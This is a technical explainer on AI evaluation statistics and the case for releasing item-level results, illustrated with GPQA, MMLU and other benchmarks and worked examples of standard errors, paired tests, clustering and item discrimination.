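# Releasing evaluation data and statistical models so that others can combine and re-analyse AI results

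## What an AI evaluation records and what usually gets published

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, then collects and marks its responses. Developers quote the scores when they launch a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments treat them as evidence about a model's abilities and risks. Readers mostly see one number per test, which is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate results. Evaluators rarely publish those results, the conditions that produced them, or the statistical assumptions behind the reported score. A growing number of researchers argue that they should, so that people other than the model's developer can check the score and reuse the data.

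### One evaluation from start to finish

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because several organisations run it and describe how. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 198 multiple-choice questions, and specialists at PhD level get between 65% and 70% of them right. An item is one question or task in an evaluation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word "task" instead, and some software uses "sample". Each GPQA item consists of the question, four options and a record of which option is correct.

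The harness is the software that presents items to a model and collects and scores its answers. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a widely used harness. The harness wraps each item in a prompt, a block of text with instructions on how to answer, and prompts vary between harnesses. A comparison of four public implementations of GPQA Diamond in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, found four different prompts. The default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

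That probably doesn't matter much for this test and a recent model. When the newsletter's team varied prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the spread was about as large when they changed nothing. Elsewhere it has mattered a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared repository of results, cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, a gap due entirely to the choice of harness.

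Besides the temperature, the evaluator sets a limit on response length, a reasoning-effort level for models that have one, and a provider, the company whose servers run the model. Gradient Updates found that some providers cut responses short, and that one route to Amazon's service lost the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a low result comes from the model or from a fault in how it was served.

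The model then attempts each item. Each attempt is called a run, and evaluators often make several because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes. One cause is the way providers process requests in batches. The version of GPQA Diamond written for Inspect makes four runs per item by default. Epoch AI makes 16 for most models, which gives 3,168 responses per model on this small test. Each run leaves a transcript, which is the full text of the attempt, including any tool calls. The transcript is short for a multiple-choice question but can be very long for an agent that spends hours on a programming task, and a log file can reach several gigabytes.

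A grader, which can be a person, program or model, then decides whether each answer is correct. GPQA Diamond needs only a program that searches the response for a letter in the required format, but even this simple step can distort a result. Epoch AI recorded a score of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because responses in the wrong format score nothing. For open-ended tasks the grader is often a second language model, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep that model's logs too.

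What comes out is a table of scores by item and run. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, the documentation for one company's evaluation software, has a miniature example with two items and three runs each:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The average over the whole table is 0.5. A model that always solved item 0 and never solved item 1 would also average 0.5. But if success means at least one correct answer in three tries, the model in the table scores 100% and the second model scores 50%. If success means three correct answers out of three, the model in the table scores 0% and the second model still scores 50%.

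Evaluators usually publish an average score for the whole evaluation. For example, the Inspect Evals documentation page *GPQA* lists GPQA Diamond accuracies of 0.652 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 0.717 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.929 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from one run per item in December 2025. According to a note, Gemini completed only 197 of the 198 items. Its accuracy rounds to 0.929 whether the evaluator counted the missing item as wrong (184 of 198) or left it out (183 of 197), so readers cannot tell from the score how the item was treated.

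Evaluators normally publish only averages, and the data behind them stay on the evaluator's disk or disappear. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper that also launches an archive called OpenEval, points out that every benchmark run already generates item-level data, which consist of the test conditions and each item's content, response and score. Evaluators routinely discard these data after averaging, the paper says, though keeping them takes little effort. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation by default, with the settings, each item's input, output, correct answer and score, and the aggregate results. If someone later corrects a grade, the log keeps the old score beside the new one and records who made the change and why.

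### Standard error, statistical model and likelihood

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with one run per question. The score is 83%, but another 100 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, owing to chance. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards agency, gives the usual recipe: divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For results that are all 0 or 1, this becomes

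$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, from roughly 76% to 90%.

That recipe rests on a picture of how the results came about. A statistical model writes the picture down: it is a formula giving the probability of every possible set of results for given values of the unknown quantities. Here there is one unknown, the model's underlying success rate, written θ. If every question has the same chance θ of a correct answer, and one answer has no bearing on the next, then the probability of exactly k correct answers is the binomial formula

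$$P(k \mid \theta) = \binom{100}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{100-k}.$$

The factor θᵏ is the chance that k particular questions are all answered correctly, the next factor is the chance that the rest are all wrong, and the bracket at the front counts the ways of choosing the k questions. If θ is 0.8, the formula gives a probability for each number of correct answers from 0 to 100, and these probabilities add up to one.

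Once the evaluation is over, k is no longer open. Putting in 83 leaves θ as the only thing that can vary:

$$L(\theta) = \binom{100}{83}\,\theta^{83}(1-\theta)^{17}.$$

This is the likelihood, the statistical model with the observed results put in, read as a function of the unknown quantities.

| Success rate θ | Likelihood of 83 correct |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0012 |
| 0.80 | 0.079 |
| 0.83 | 0.106 |
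| 0.90 | 0.011 |

The likelihood curve peaks at 0.83. The observed result is nearly as likely at a success rate of 0.80, but almost ninety times less likely at 0.70 than at the peak. The likelihood alone does not give the probability that θ has a given value. That also requires a prior, which states how plausible each value was before the test.

The likelihood is enough for some purposes, but many standard methods also need the probabilities of results that did not occur, as *Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) explains in its case for open publication in particle physics. For example, to judge whether 83 correct answers out of 100 is surprisingly high for a model whose true rate is 75%, we calculate the chance of 83 or more correct. This means adding up the formula's values for every score from 83 to 100, which gives just under 4%. The likelihood covers only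 the observed score of 83, so this calculation requires the full statistical model.

The binomial formula is also an assumption, and it can be wrong. If the 100 answers came from four runs on each of 25 questions, and the model nearly always repeated its earlier success or failure, the evaluator has only about 25 independent pieces of evidence. The standard error then doubles to about 7.5 points, while the score stays at 83%. The grader might also make mistakes, in which case its error rate enters the formula as a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the results but is not what one wants to measure. Two analysts who use different formulas on identical data can report different uncertainties, and sometimes different scores.

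### What third parties want to do with the results

On the Inspect Evals figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.1 by 6.5 points, and the standard errors of their scores are 3.2 and 3.4 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6.5 points, in either direction, about one time in six. But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same 198 questions. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but it requires the item-level scores.

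Combining the results of several evaluations into one estimate is harder. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's 16 runs of the same model averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used. Averaging the two results to get 60% would mix measurements that differ in unknown ways, and there is no principled way to do better without the settings.

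Re-analysis means applying a different scoring rule or statistical method to results already collected. Someone who suspected that Yi-34B-Chat knew more than its 15% score suggests could rescore the saved responses, accepting answers in any recognisable format, without running the model again. Re-analysis tends to need more detailed data than combining results does. Similarly, Cranmer and colleagues observe that in physics, combining published likelihoods does not usually require access to the separate components of each one, but some kinds of reinterpretation do.

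### Five levels of release

How much of this a third party can do depends on what the evaluator hands over. There are five broad levels.

1. A summary score lets readers rank models.
2. A score with its uncertainty and settings lets them judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, and whether two evaluators ran the same test.
3. Item-level scores, one for each item and run, let them compare models on the same questions and recompute the average under another rule.
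4. Transcripts let them grade the answers again and find failures that had nothing to do with the model's ability, such as truncated responses.
5. The statistical model, with code, lets them see which assumptions lead from the data to the claim, change those assumptions, and join the analysis to data of their own.

An evaluator who uses Inspect has most of the first four levels in one file. The header contains the settings and aggregate scores, a summary view adds the score for each item, and the full log has the transcripts. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn the same log into a table with one row per evaluation, item, message or event. To release less, the evaluator mostly just has to cut the file down. No harness log contains the fifth level, the statistical model, so someone has to write it. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret could publish the model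 with item-level scores and hold back every transcript.

Most public results are at the first level or a little above it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the few settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. The temperature was missing in 93.9% and the limit on response length in 95.6%. Some of these settings may be in a paper or repository that the collection did not capture, so the true gap is perhaps smaller, but a reader would still have to find them. Outside checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. In the 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings,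 and the developers supplied none.

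## What cannot be worked out from summary scores

### When the total is enough

In one common case a summary loses nothing. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions, has the same chance θ of answering each one correctly, and its success on one question has no bearing on the next. The probability of any particular pattern of 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones is then

$$\theta^{83}(1-\theta)^{17},$$

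whichever 17 questions the model missed. The binomial likelihood from the previous section is this expression multiplied by a constant. So someone holding all 100 results learns nothing more about θ than someone who knows only that the model got 83 out of 100. Statisticians call a summary like this sufficient.

The previous section's method for calculating the standard error of right-or-wrong scores still applies when questions differ in difficulty, as long as the evaluator drew them independently from a larger pool and wants to know the average success rate across that pool. The method needs only the score and the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts from these assumptions.

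An outsider with the same two numbers can also calculate a better error bar. The usual one, two standard errors either way, assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but fails on smaller, specialised ones. The Wilson interval is more reliable on small samples. For 83 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 74% to 89%, while the usual method gives 76% to 90%. Anyone can make the switch if the evaluator published the number of questions as well as the score.

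When answers can earn partial credit, the average alone doesn't determine the standard error. If each of 100 answers earns half a point, the average is 50% and the standard error is zero. If 50 answers earn full marks and 50 earn nothing, the average is still 50%, but the standard error is 5 points. The formula for right-or-wrong answers gives the largest standard error possible for a given average, so for partial credit it gives only an upper limit. Miller found that Meta used this formula for fractional scores in its report on the Llama 3 models, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

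### Two models on the same questions

Most comparisons give both models the same questions. Suppose model A answers 83% of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 87% of the same 400, so A gets 68 wrong and B gets 52. These totals alone don't show whether the gap of 16 questions reflects a real difference or luck.

The standard tool for comparing two models' right-or-wrong results on the same questions is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the questions on which both agree carry no information about a difference. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, writes b for the number of disagreements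 that favour one model and c for the number that favour the other. Under that assumption, b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and probability one half, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

Suppose first that A misses everything B misses, plus 16 more. The models then disagree on 16 questions, and B wins them all. Sixteen heads in a row has probability 2⁻¹⁶, and doubling it to allow for sixteen tails gives

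$$p = 2 \times 2^{-16} = \frac{1}{32{,}768} \approx 0.00003.$$

Now suppose instead that the two models never miss the same question. They disagree on all 68 + 52 = 120 questions that either one missed, and B wins 68 of them. The calculation becomes

$$p = 2\sum_{j=68}^{120}\binom{120}{j}\,2^{-120} \approx 0.17.$$

Analysts often replace the long sum with an approximation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, does the exact calculation below 25 disagreements and uses a chi-square formula above that, with a correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c. Here the corrected formula also gives 0.17, compared with 0.14 without the correction.

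Other amounts of overlap fall in between:

| Both models wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 31 | 37 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 68 | 52 | 0.17 |

Nine shared errors is about what chance would produce if the models' mistakes were unrelated. The gap between the models has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if they share at least 31 errors. All of these patterns are compatible with the published 83% and 87%. When two models get a and b questions right out of n, the number that both get right can be anything from max(0, a + b − n) to min(a, b). For A and B, this range is 280 to 332. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range to study image classifiers before and after the images are distorted.

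Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference shows where the missing information enters. Take the difference between the two models' scores on each question and average it. The variance of that average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A)+\text{Var}(s_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}.$$

For right-or-wrong scores, a reader can calculate the two variances from the totals (0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141 for model A and 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113 for model B), but not the covariance. The covariance is the share of questions that both models got right, minus the product of the two scores. If A misses every question that B misses, the covariance is 0.83 − 0.83 × 0.87 = 0.108 and the standard error of the gap is 1.0 point. If they never miss the same question, the covariance is 0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02 and the standard error is 2.7 points. With only the totals, the best a reader can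 do is set the covariance to zero, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

Real models tend to fail on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular evaluations. In the previous section's GPQA Diamond comparison, chance would produce a gap as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5.1 about one time in six if the scores were independent, about one time in ten at a correlation of 0.3, and about one time in ninety at 0.7.

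The ratio of paired to unpaired standard errors varies even more in fine-tuning experiments, where researchers test a model before and after extra training. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), each comparison used 100 shared questions. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model, so no single correction factor would work for all of them.

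Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Readers who lack the paired data can use this as a rule of thumb. When the two models have similar standard errors, it amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5, in the middle of Anthropic's range. For A and B, it gives a standard error of about 1.9 points and a p-value of about 0.03, so B would count as better. The rule is probably a sensible first guess, and better than treating the scores as independent. But it is an average over many pairs, and Wang could find it only because leaderboards had released their question-level results.

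As Wang also points out, a leaderboard cannot in general show how uncertain the gap between two models is by printing one error bar beside each model. That uncertainty depends on which two models are compared. Two versions of the same model may give nearly identical answers, so that a small gap between them is meaningful, while the same gap between either version and an unrelated model could easily be noise.

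Miller recommends that reports include the difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models they compare. These figures are a compact substitute for item-level scores, but only for models in the same report. For right-or-wrong results, the correlation, the two scores and the number of questions are enough to work out how many questions both models got right, and so to run the exact test. When another developer releases a model six months later, nobody can calculate its correlation with the older ones unless someone has kept their question-by-question scores. The Ukrainian grammar study's public files contain the raw scores for all 19 of its models, so anyone can test any of the 171 possible pairs, or add a twentieth model, without running the first 19 again.

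The two sets of scores also have to be matched image by image. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images and a classifier whose predictions count only when its confidence reaches 0.8. On the clean images, the classifier is right both times, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. After distortion, it is right once, at 0.6, and wrong once, at 0.8. If the image that began at 0.9 is now at 0.6, the classifier has become too cautious on an image it still gets right. If that image is now at 0.8, the classifier has gone from a confident correct answer to a confident error. Even with complete records for both sets, nobody can tell which happened without knowing which scores belong to the same image.

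The covariance also matters when deciding how many questions to write for an evaluation. Miller calculates that 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap at the 5% level between two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of zero, the same formula gives about 1,450. An evaluator who wants to plan on the smaller number needs an estimate of the correlation from earlier question-level data.

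### Reading overlapping intervals

Leaderboard readers are often advised to check whether two models' confidence intervals overlap and, if they do, to treat the models as no different. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of two models scoring 83 and 87 on a set of 100 questions. It puts the interval around 83% at 74% to 89%, and suggests that because the two intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better.

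When two models get 17 and 13 of 100 questions wrong, no pattern in the item-level data could make the difference significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value is lowest if the weaker model misses the same 13 questions as the stronger one and 4 more. The models then differ on only those 4 questions, and a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × 2⁻⁴ = 0.125. If they share no errors, p is 0.58.

This reasoning doesn't hold for larger tests. With 400 questions, the Wilson intervals still overlap (79% to 86% and 83% to 90%), but the p-value may be as low as 0.00003.

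Requiring that two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ, even when the scores come from separate samples. The intervals stop overlapping once the difference between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), but the difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If the standard errors are equal, a difference of between 2.8 and 3.9 standard errors is significant even though the intervals overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although p for the difference is 0.03.

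The same guide gives two rules that hold for separate samples. If the intervals don't overlap, p is below 0.05, and if one interval contains the other group's estimate, p is above 0.05. When both models answer the same questions, the first rule still holds, because the standard error of a paired difference can never exceed SE_A + SE_B. The second can fail badly. Suppose two models score 84% and 87% on the same 400 questions. The interval around 87% contains 84%, but if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses and 12 more, p is about 0.0005.

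### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is drawn separately from the pool, but many tests use groups of related questions. In the reading-comprehension test DROP, several questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, poses each problem in ten languages.

Suppose a test has 100 questions on 50 passages, two per passage, and a model scores 50%. If its results on the two questions about a passage are independent, the standard error is 5.0 points. If it always gets both right or both wrong, the test amounts to only 50 independent trials, and the standard error is 7.1 points. The score and the number of questions are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to work out the standard error.

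The correction, which Miller takes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^{2} = \text{SE}^{2} + \frac{2}{n^{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j.$$

Here d is a question's score minus the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of questions from the same group. Each product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. In the example with 50 passages where partners always match, each passage contributes one product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the 50 products sum to 12.5. This adds 2 × 12.5/100² = 0.0025 to the ordinary variance of 0.0025, so the standard error is √0.005, or about 0.071.

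Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions. Miller lists DROP with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, so for these models it was only as precise as a test of about a thousand independent questions. RACE-H is also a reading test with several questions per passage, but its correction is small, so readers can't guess the size of the correction from a test's format. Anyone can look up which questions share a passage, since the test is public, but the formula also requires knowing which of them the model got right.

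An evaluator could publish the clustered standard error with the score, which would be enough for one model on its own. To compare two models on grouped questions, the analyst has to apply the formula to the differences between their scores on each question, which requires the question-level results for both models. The right grouping also depends on what the analyst wants to know. MGSM should be grouped by problem to estimate how a model would do on new mathematics problems, but by language to estimate how it would do in new languages. An analyst who needs one grouping can't calculate its standard error from one that assumed the other.

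Related items also occur outside reading tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with several paraphrases of each question. To estimate the uncertainty, the analysis repeatedly draws random samples of questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, because counting every paraphrase separately would overstate the evidence.

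Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much these adjustments can change a decision. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics test MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on the programming test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. A buyer counting wins would pick Dreadnought. With paired differences, and clustering for MGSM, the interval for Galleon's lead on MATH runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

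In their talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, the statistical software developers Kuhn and Couch (2025) accept that Miller's approach is correct but call it "very myopic". They would fit one statistical model to all the results, with a separate term for the difficulty of each question. Their method needs at least as much detail as Miller's, since it starts from a record of every question, model and run.

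### One name for different measurements

Even a perfect standard error describes only the measurement that the evaluator actually made, and two evaluators can use the same name for different measurements. Perplexity is a simple case. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The software adds up a penalty, the loss L, for each successive piece of the text according to how improbable the model thought it was, then divides by the number of pieces N and takes the exponential:

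$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}.$$

N can count words or tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. Batzner and colleagues calculated both versions on the same text, WikiText, with the same total loss:

| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Researchers often use perplexity to check how much compression harms a model. The evaluation scripts that come with some compression methods calculate it per token, while EleutherAI's widely used LM Evaluation Harness reports it per word and per byte. Someone who compressed Llama-2-7B, got 8.79 from the harness and compared it with a published 5.47 would think the compression had done serious harm, when the whole difference could come from the different denominators.

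A reader who knows the number of tokens per word can convert per-token perplexity to per-word perplexity by raising it to that power. The ratio of tokens to words is about 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. It differs because each model splits text in its own way, which also makes per-token perplexities a poor basis for comparing models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is half of OPT-6.7B's per token but 72% of it per word. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes how the LM Evaluation Harness avoids this problem by dividing by the number of words or bytes, which depends only on the text.

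The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are harder to reconcile. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives an average of 63.4%, but that year people noticed that the model scored far lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports running several models through three public implementations of the test. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, 63.6% with the test's original code and 48.8% with the EleutherAI harness that the leaderboard used. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance accounts for less than a point of the gap.

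All three implementations gave the model five worked examples before each question, and their prompts differed only in small details, such as whether a line naming the subject came first. They differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. HELM had the model write its answer, so a model whose most probable next word was not one of these letters got no credit. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

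No constant can convert one set of scores into another, as some of Hugging Face's results show:

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scores 15 points lower under the EleutherAI harness than under HELM, LLaMA 7B scores about the same, and GPT-NeoX 20B scores nearly 8 points higher. The ranking also changes, with LLaMA 65B 6.6 points ahead of Falcon 40B under HELM but 3.9 points behind it under the harness.

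Publishing the right-or-wrong result for every question would not have made these scores comparable either. Readers could have seen which questions had different results, but somebody would still have had to run the model again, because the probability of an answer's letter cannot be calculated from the probability of the complete answer. Readers most needed a precise description of the scoring method. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that uses one standard prompt format for all models and publishes every raw prompt and prediction.

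The name of the harness alone does not identify the scoring method. After the discrepancy came to light, contributors rewrote the EleutherAI harness's version of MMLU to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all its models. A 2023 MMLU score from "the EleutherAI harness" could reflect either scoring method, unless the record also gives the version of the code.

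## Item-level results: what they contain and what they reveal

### What a usable record holds

After LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores, it is clear that a usable record has to describe the test as well as the result. OpenEval stores one record per item and attaches every model's responses to it. Its website shows a sample from WildBench, a test built from real users' requests:

| Field | In the sample record | What fails without it |
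|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | A code made from the benchmark's name, a timestamp and a number | Matching results across models, and so every analysis in this section |
| Item text | A user asks for answers to a set of questions, gets one answer, and asks again for all of them | Finding out why an item behaves oddly |
| Prompt actually sent | The same conversation, with no worked examples added | Telling a difference between models from a difference between prompts |
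| Model and settings | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, temperature 0, at most 12,000 tokens | Combining results from two evaluators |
| Response | The full answer, the model's reasoning, and a note that it stopped normally | Grading again, or comparing wrong answers |
| Grader | GPT-4o with a checklist of questions about the answer | Separating the grader's mistakes from the model's |
| Score | 0.78 | All the statistics |

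The score means little without the grader field. It is exactly 7/9, probably a mark of 8 on a 1–10 scale that the software rescaled to 0–1. The identifier contains the time of upload, so if two people upload the same question separately, someone may have to match the copies by their text before comparing the models.

Researchers can estimate item difficulty and discrimination, and run factor analysis, with only the item identifiers, model names and scores. To explain the results, they usually also need the item text and correct answer, and sometimes the models' responses.

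### Difficulty and discrimination

Let $x_{mi}$ be 1 if model m answers item i correctly and 0 if not. With M models, the difficulty of the item is the share that get it right:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} x_{mi}.$$

The name is confusing because a high value means an easy item. For answers that can earn partial credit, the same formula uses the average share of the maximum score.

Discrimination measures whether the models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on this item. First add up each model's score on all the other items, $R_{mi} = \sum_{j \neq i} x_{mj}$. Then correlate that with the item score across models:

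$$r_i = \frac{\sum_m (x_{mi}-p_i)(R_{mi}-\bar{R}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_{mi}-p_i)^2\,\sum_m (R_{mi}-\bar{R}_i)^2}}.$$

The rest score leaves out item i because otherwise the item would correlate partly with itself. Suppose six models score 18, 16, 14, 10, 8 and 6 on a 20-item test, and an evaluator considers adding one of three new items:

| Score on the rest | 18 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
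|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Item Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Item Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.93 |

All three items are equally difficult. Only item X helps to tell strong models from weak ones. Strong models do worse than weak ones on item Z, which might mean that its answer key is wrong.

Discrimination is undefined when every model gets an item right or every model gets it wrong, because the scores do not vary. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark with 871 items, could not calculate it for 40 items that every model solved. Some studies use a simpler index, described in *Learning More from Less* (2026), which subtracts the pass rate of the bottom 27% of models from that of the top 27%. With six models, this index would compare the best model with the worst and give item Y a perfect score, so it needs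 a larger sample of models.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies the two formulas to MMLU and to MMLU-Pro, a successor with more wrong options per question and expert review of the items. The data come from OpenEval, which at the time of the paper held 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items from 444 models. For MMLU the analysis uses 567 items and 66 models from before November 2023, and for MMLU-Pro 1,000 items and 72 models from after June 2024. Grouping the items by difficulty gives:

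| Share of models correct | MMLU items | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU-Pro items have higher average discrimination in every row, although the difference in the third row could easily be chance and the last row has only two MMLU items. This fits MMLU-Pro's aim of being a less noisy test. But at least 60% of the newer models correctly answered two thirds of these MMLU-Pro items, so the test was already becoming less able to separate them. For a quarter of the MMLU items, fewer than a fifth of models answered correctly, although guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Those items also had no discrimination on average.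 Many of them probably have low scores for reasons other than ordinary difficulty, such as a wrong answer key or a very tempting wrong option.

### How much depends on the models sampled

Both statistics depend on which models answered the item. Difficulty shifts as models improve. Discrimination also depends on how widely the sampled models differ in ability. If they are all about equally good, their rest scores differ mostly by chance and the correlation falls towards zero. MMLU-Pro's advantage might therefore come partly from the newer models and not from better items. Comparing items of similar difficulty, as the table does, doesn't rule this out, a limitation noted in the paper. Running both tests on the same models would be a cleaner comparison.

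The paper checks how much its MMLU-Pro estimates depend on which models are sampled. It expanded the pool to 122 models from 17 developers, drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models, and recalculated the estimates for each sample. Across items, the new difficulty values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 on average, and the discrimination values at 0.97. Leaving out one developer's models also changed little. Even without Qwen's 27 models, the correlation with the full-pool estimates was 0.995 for difficulty and 0.990 for discrimination.

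This is good evidence that the order of the items is stable, but weaker evidence about any single item. The average standard error of a discrimination value was 0.07, so an item estimated at 0.10 could plausibly have a true value from about zero to 0.2. The random samples also came from a pool that included the original 72 models, which makes agreement more likely. No such check was done for the 66 older models behind the MMLU figures.

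Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Two models that both answer a four-option question wrongly would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and that more accurate models tended to agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the paper's 15 models was 84% accurate, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Detecting shared mistakes requires the recorded responses, because right-or-wrong scores show only which items the models failed.

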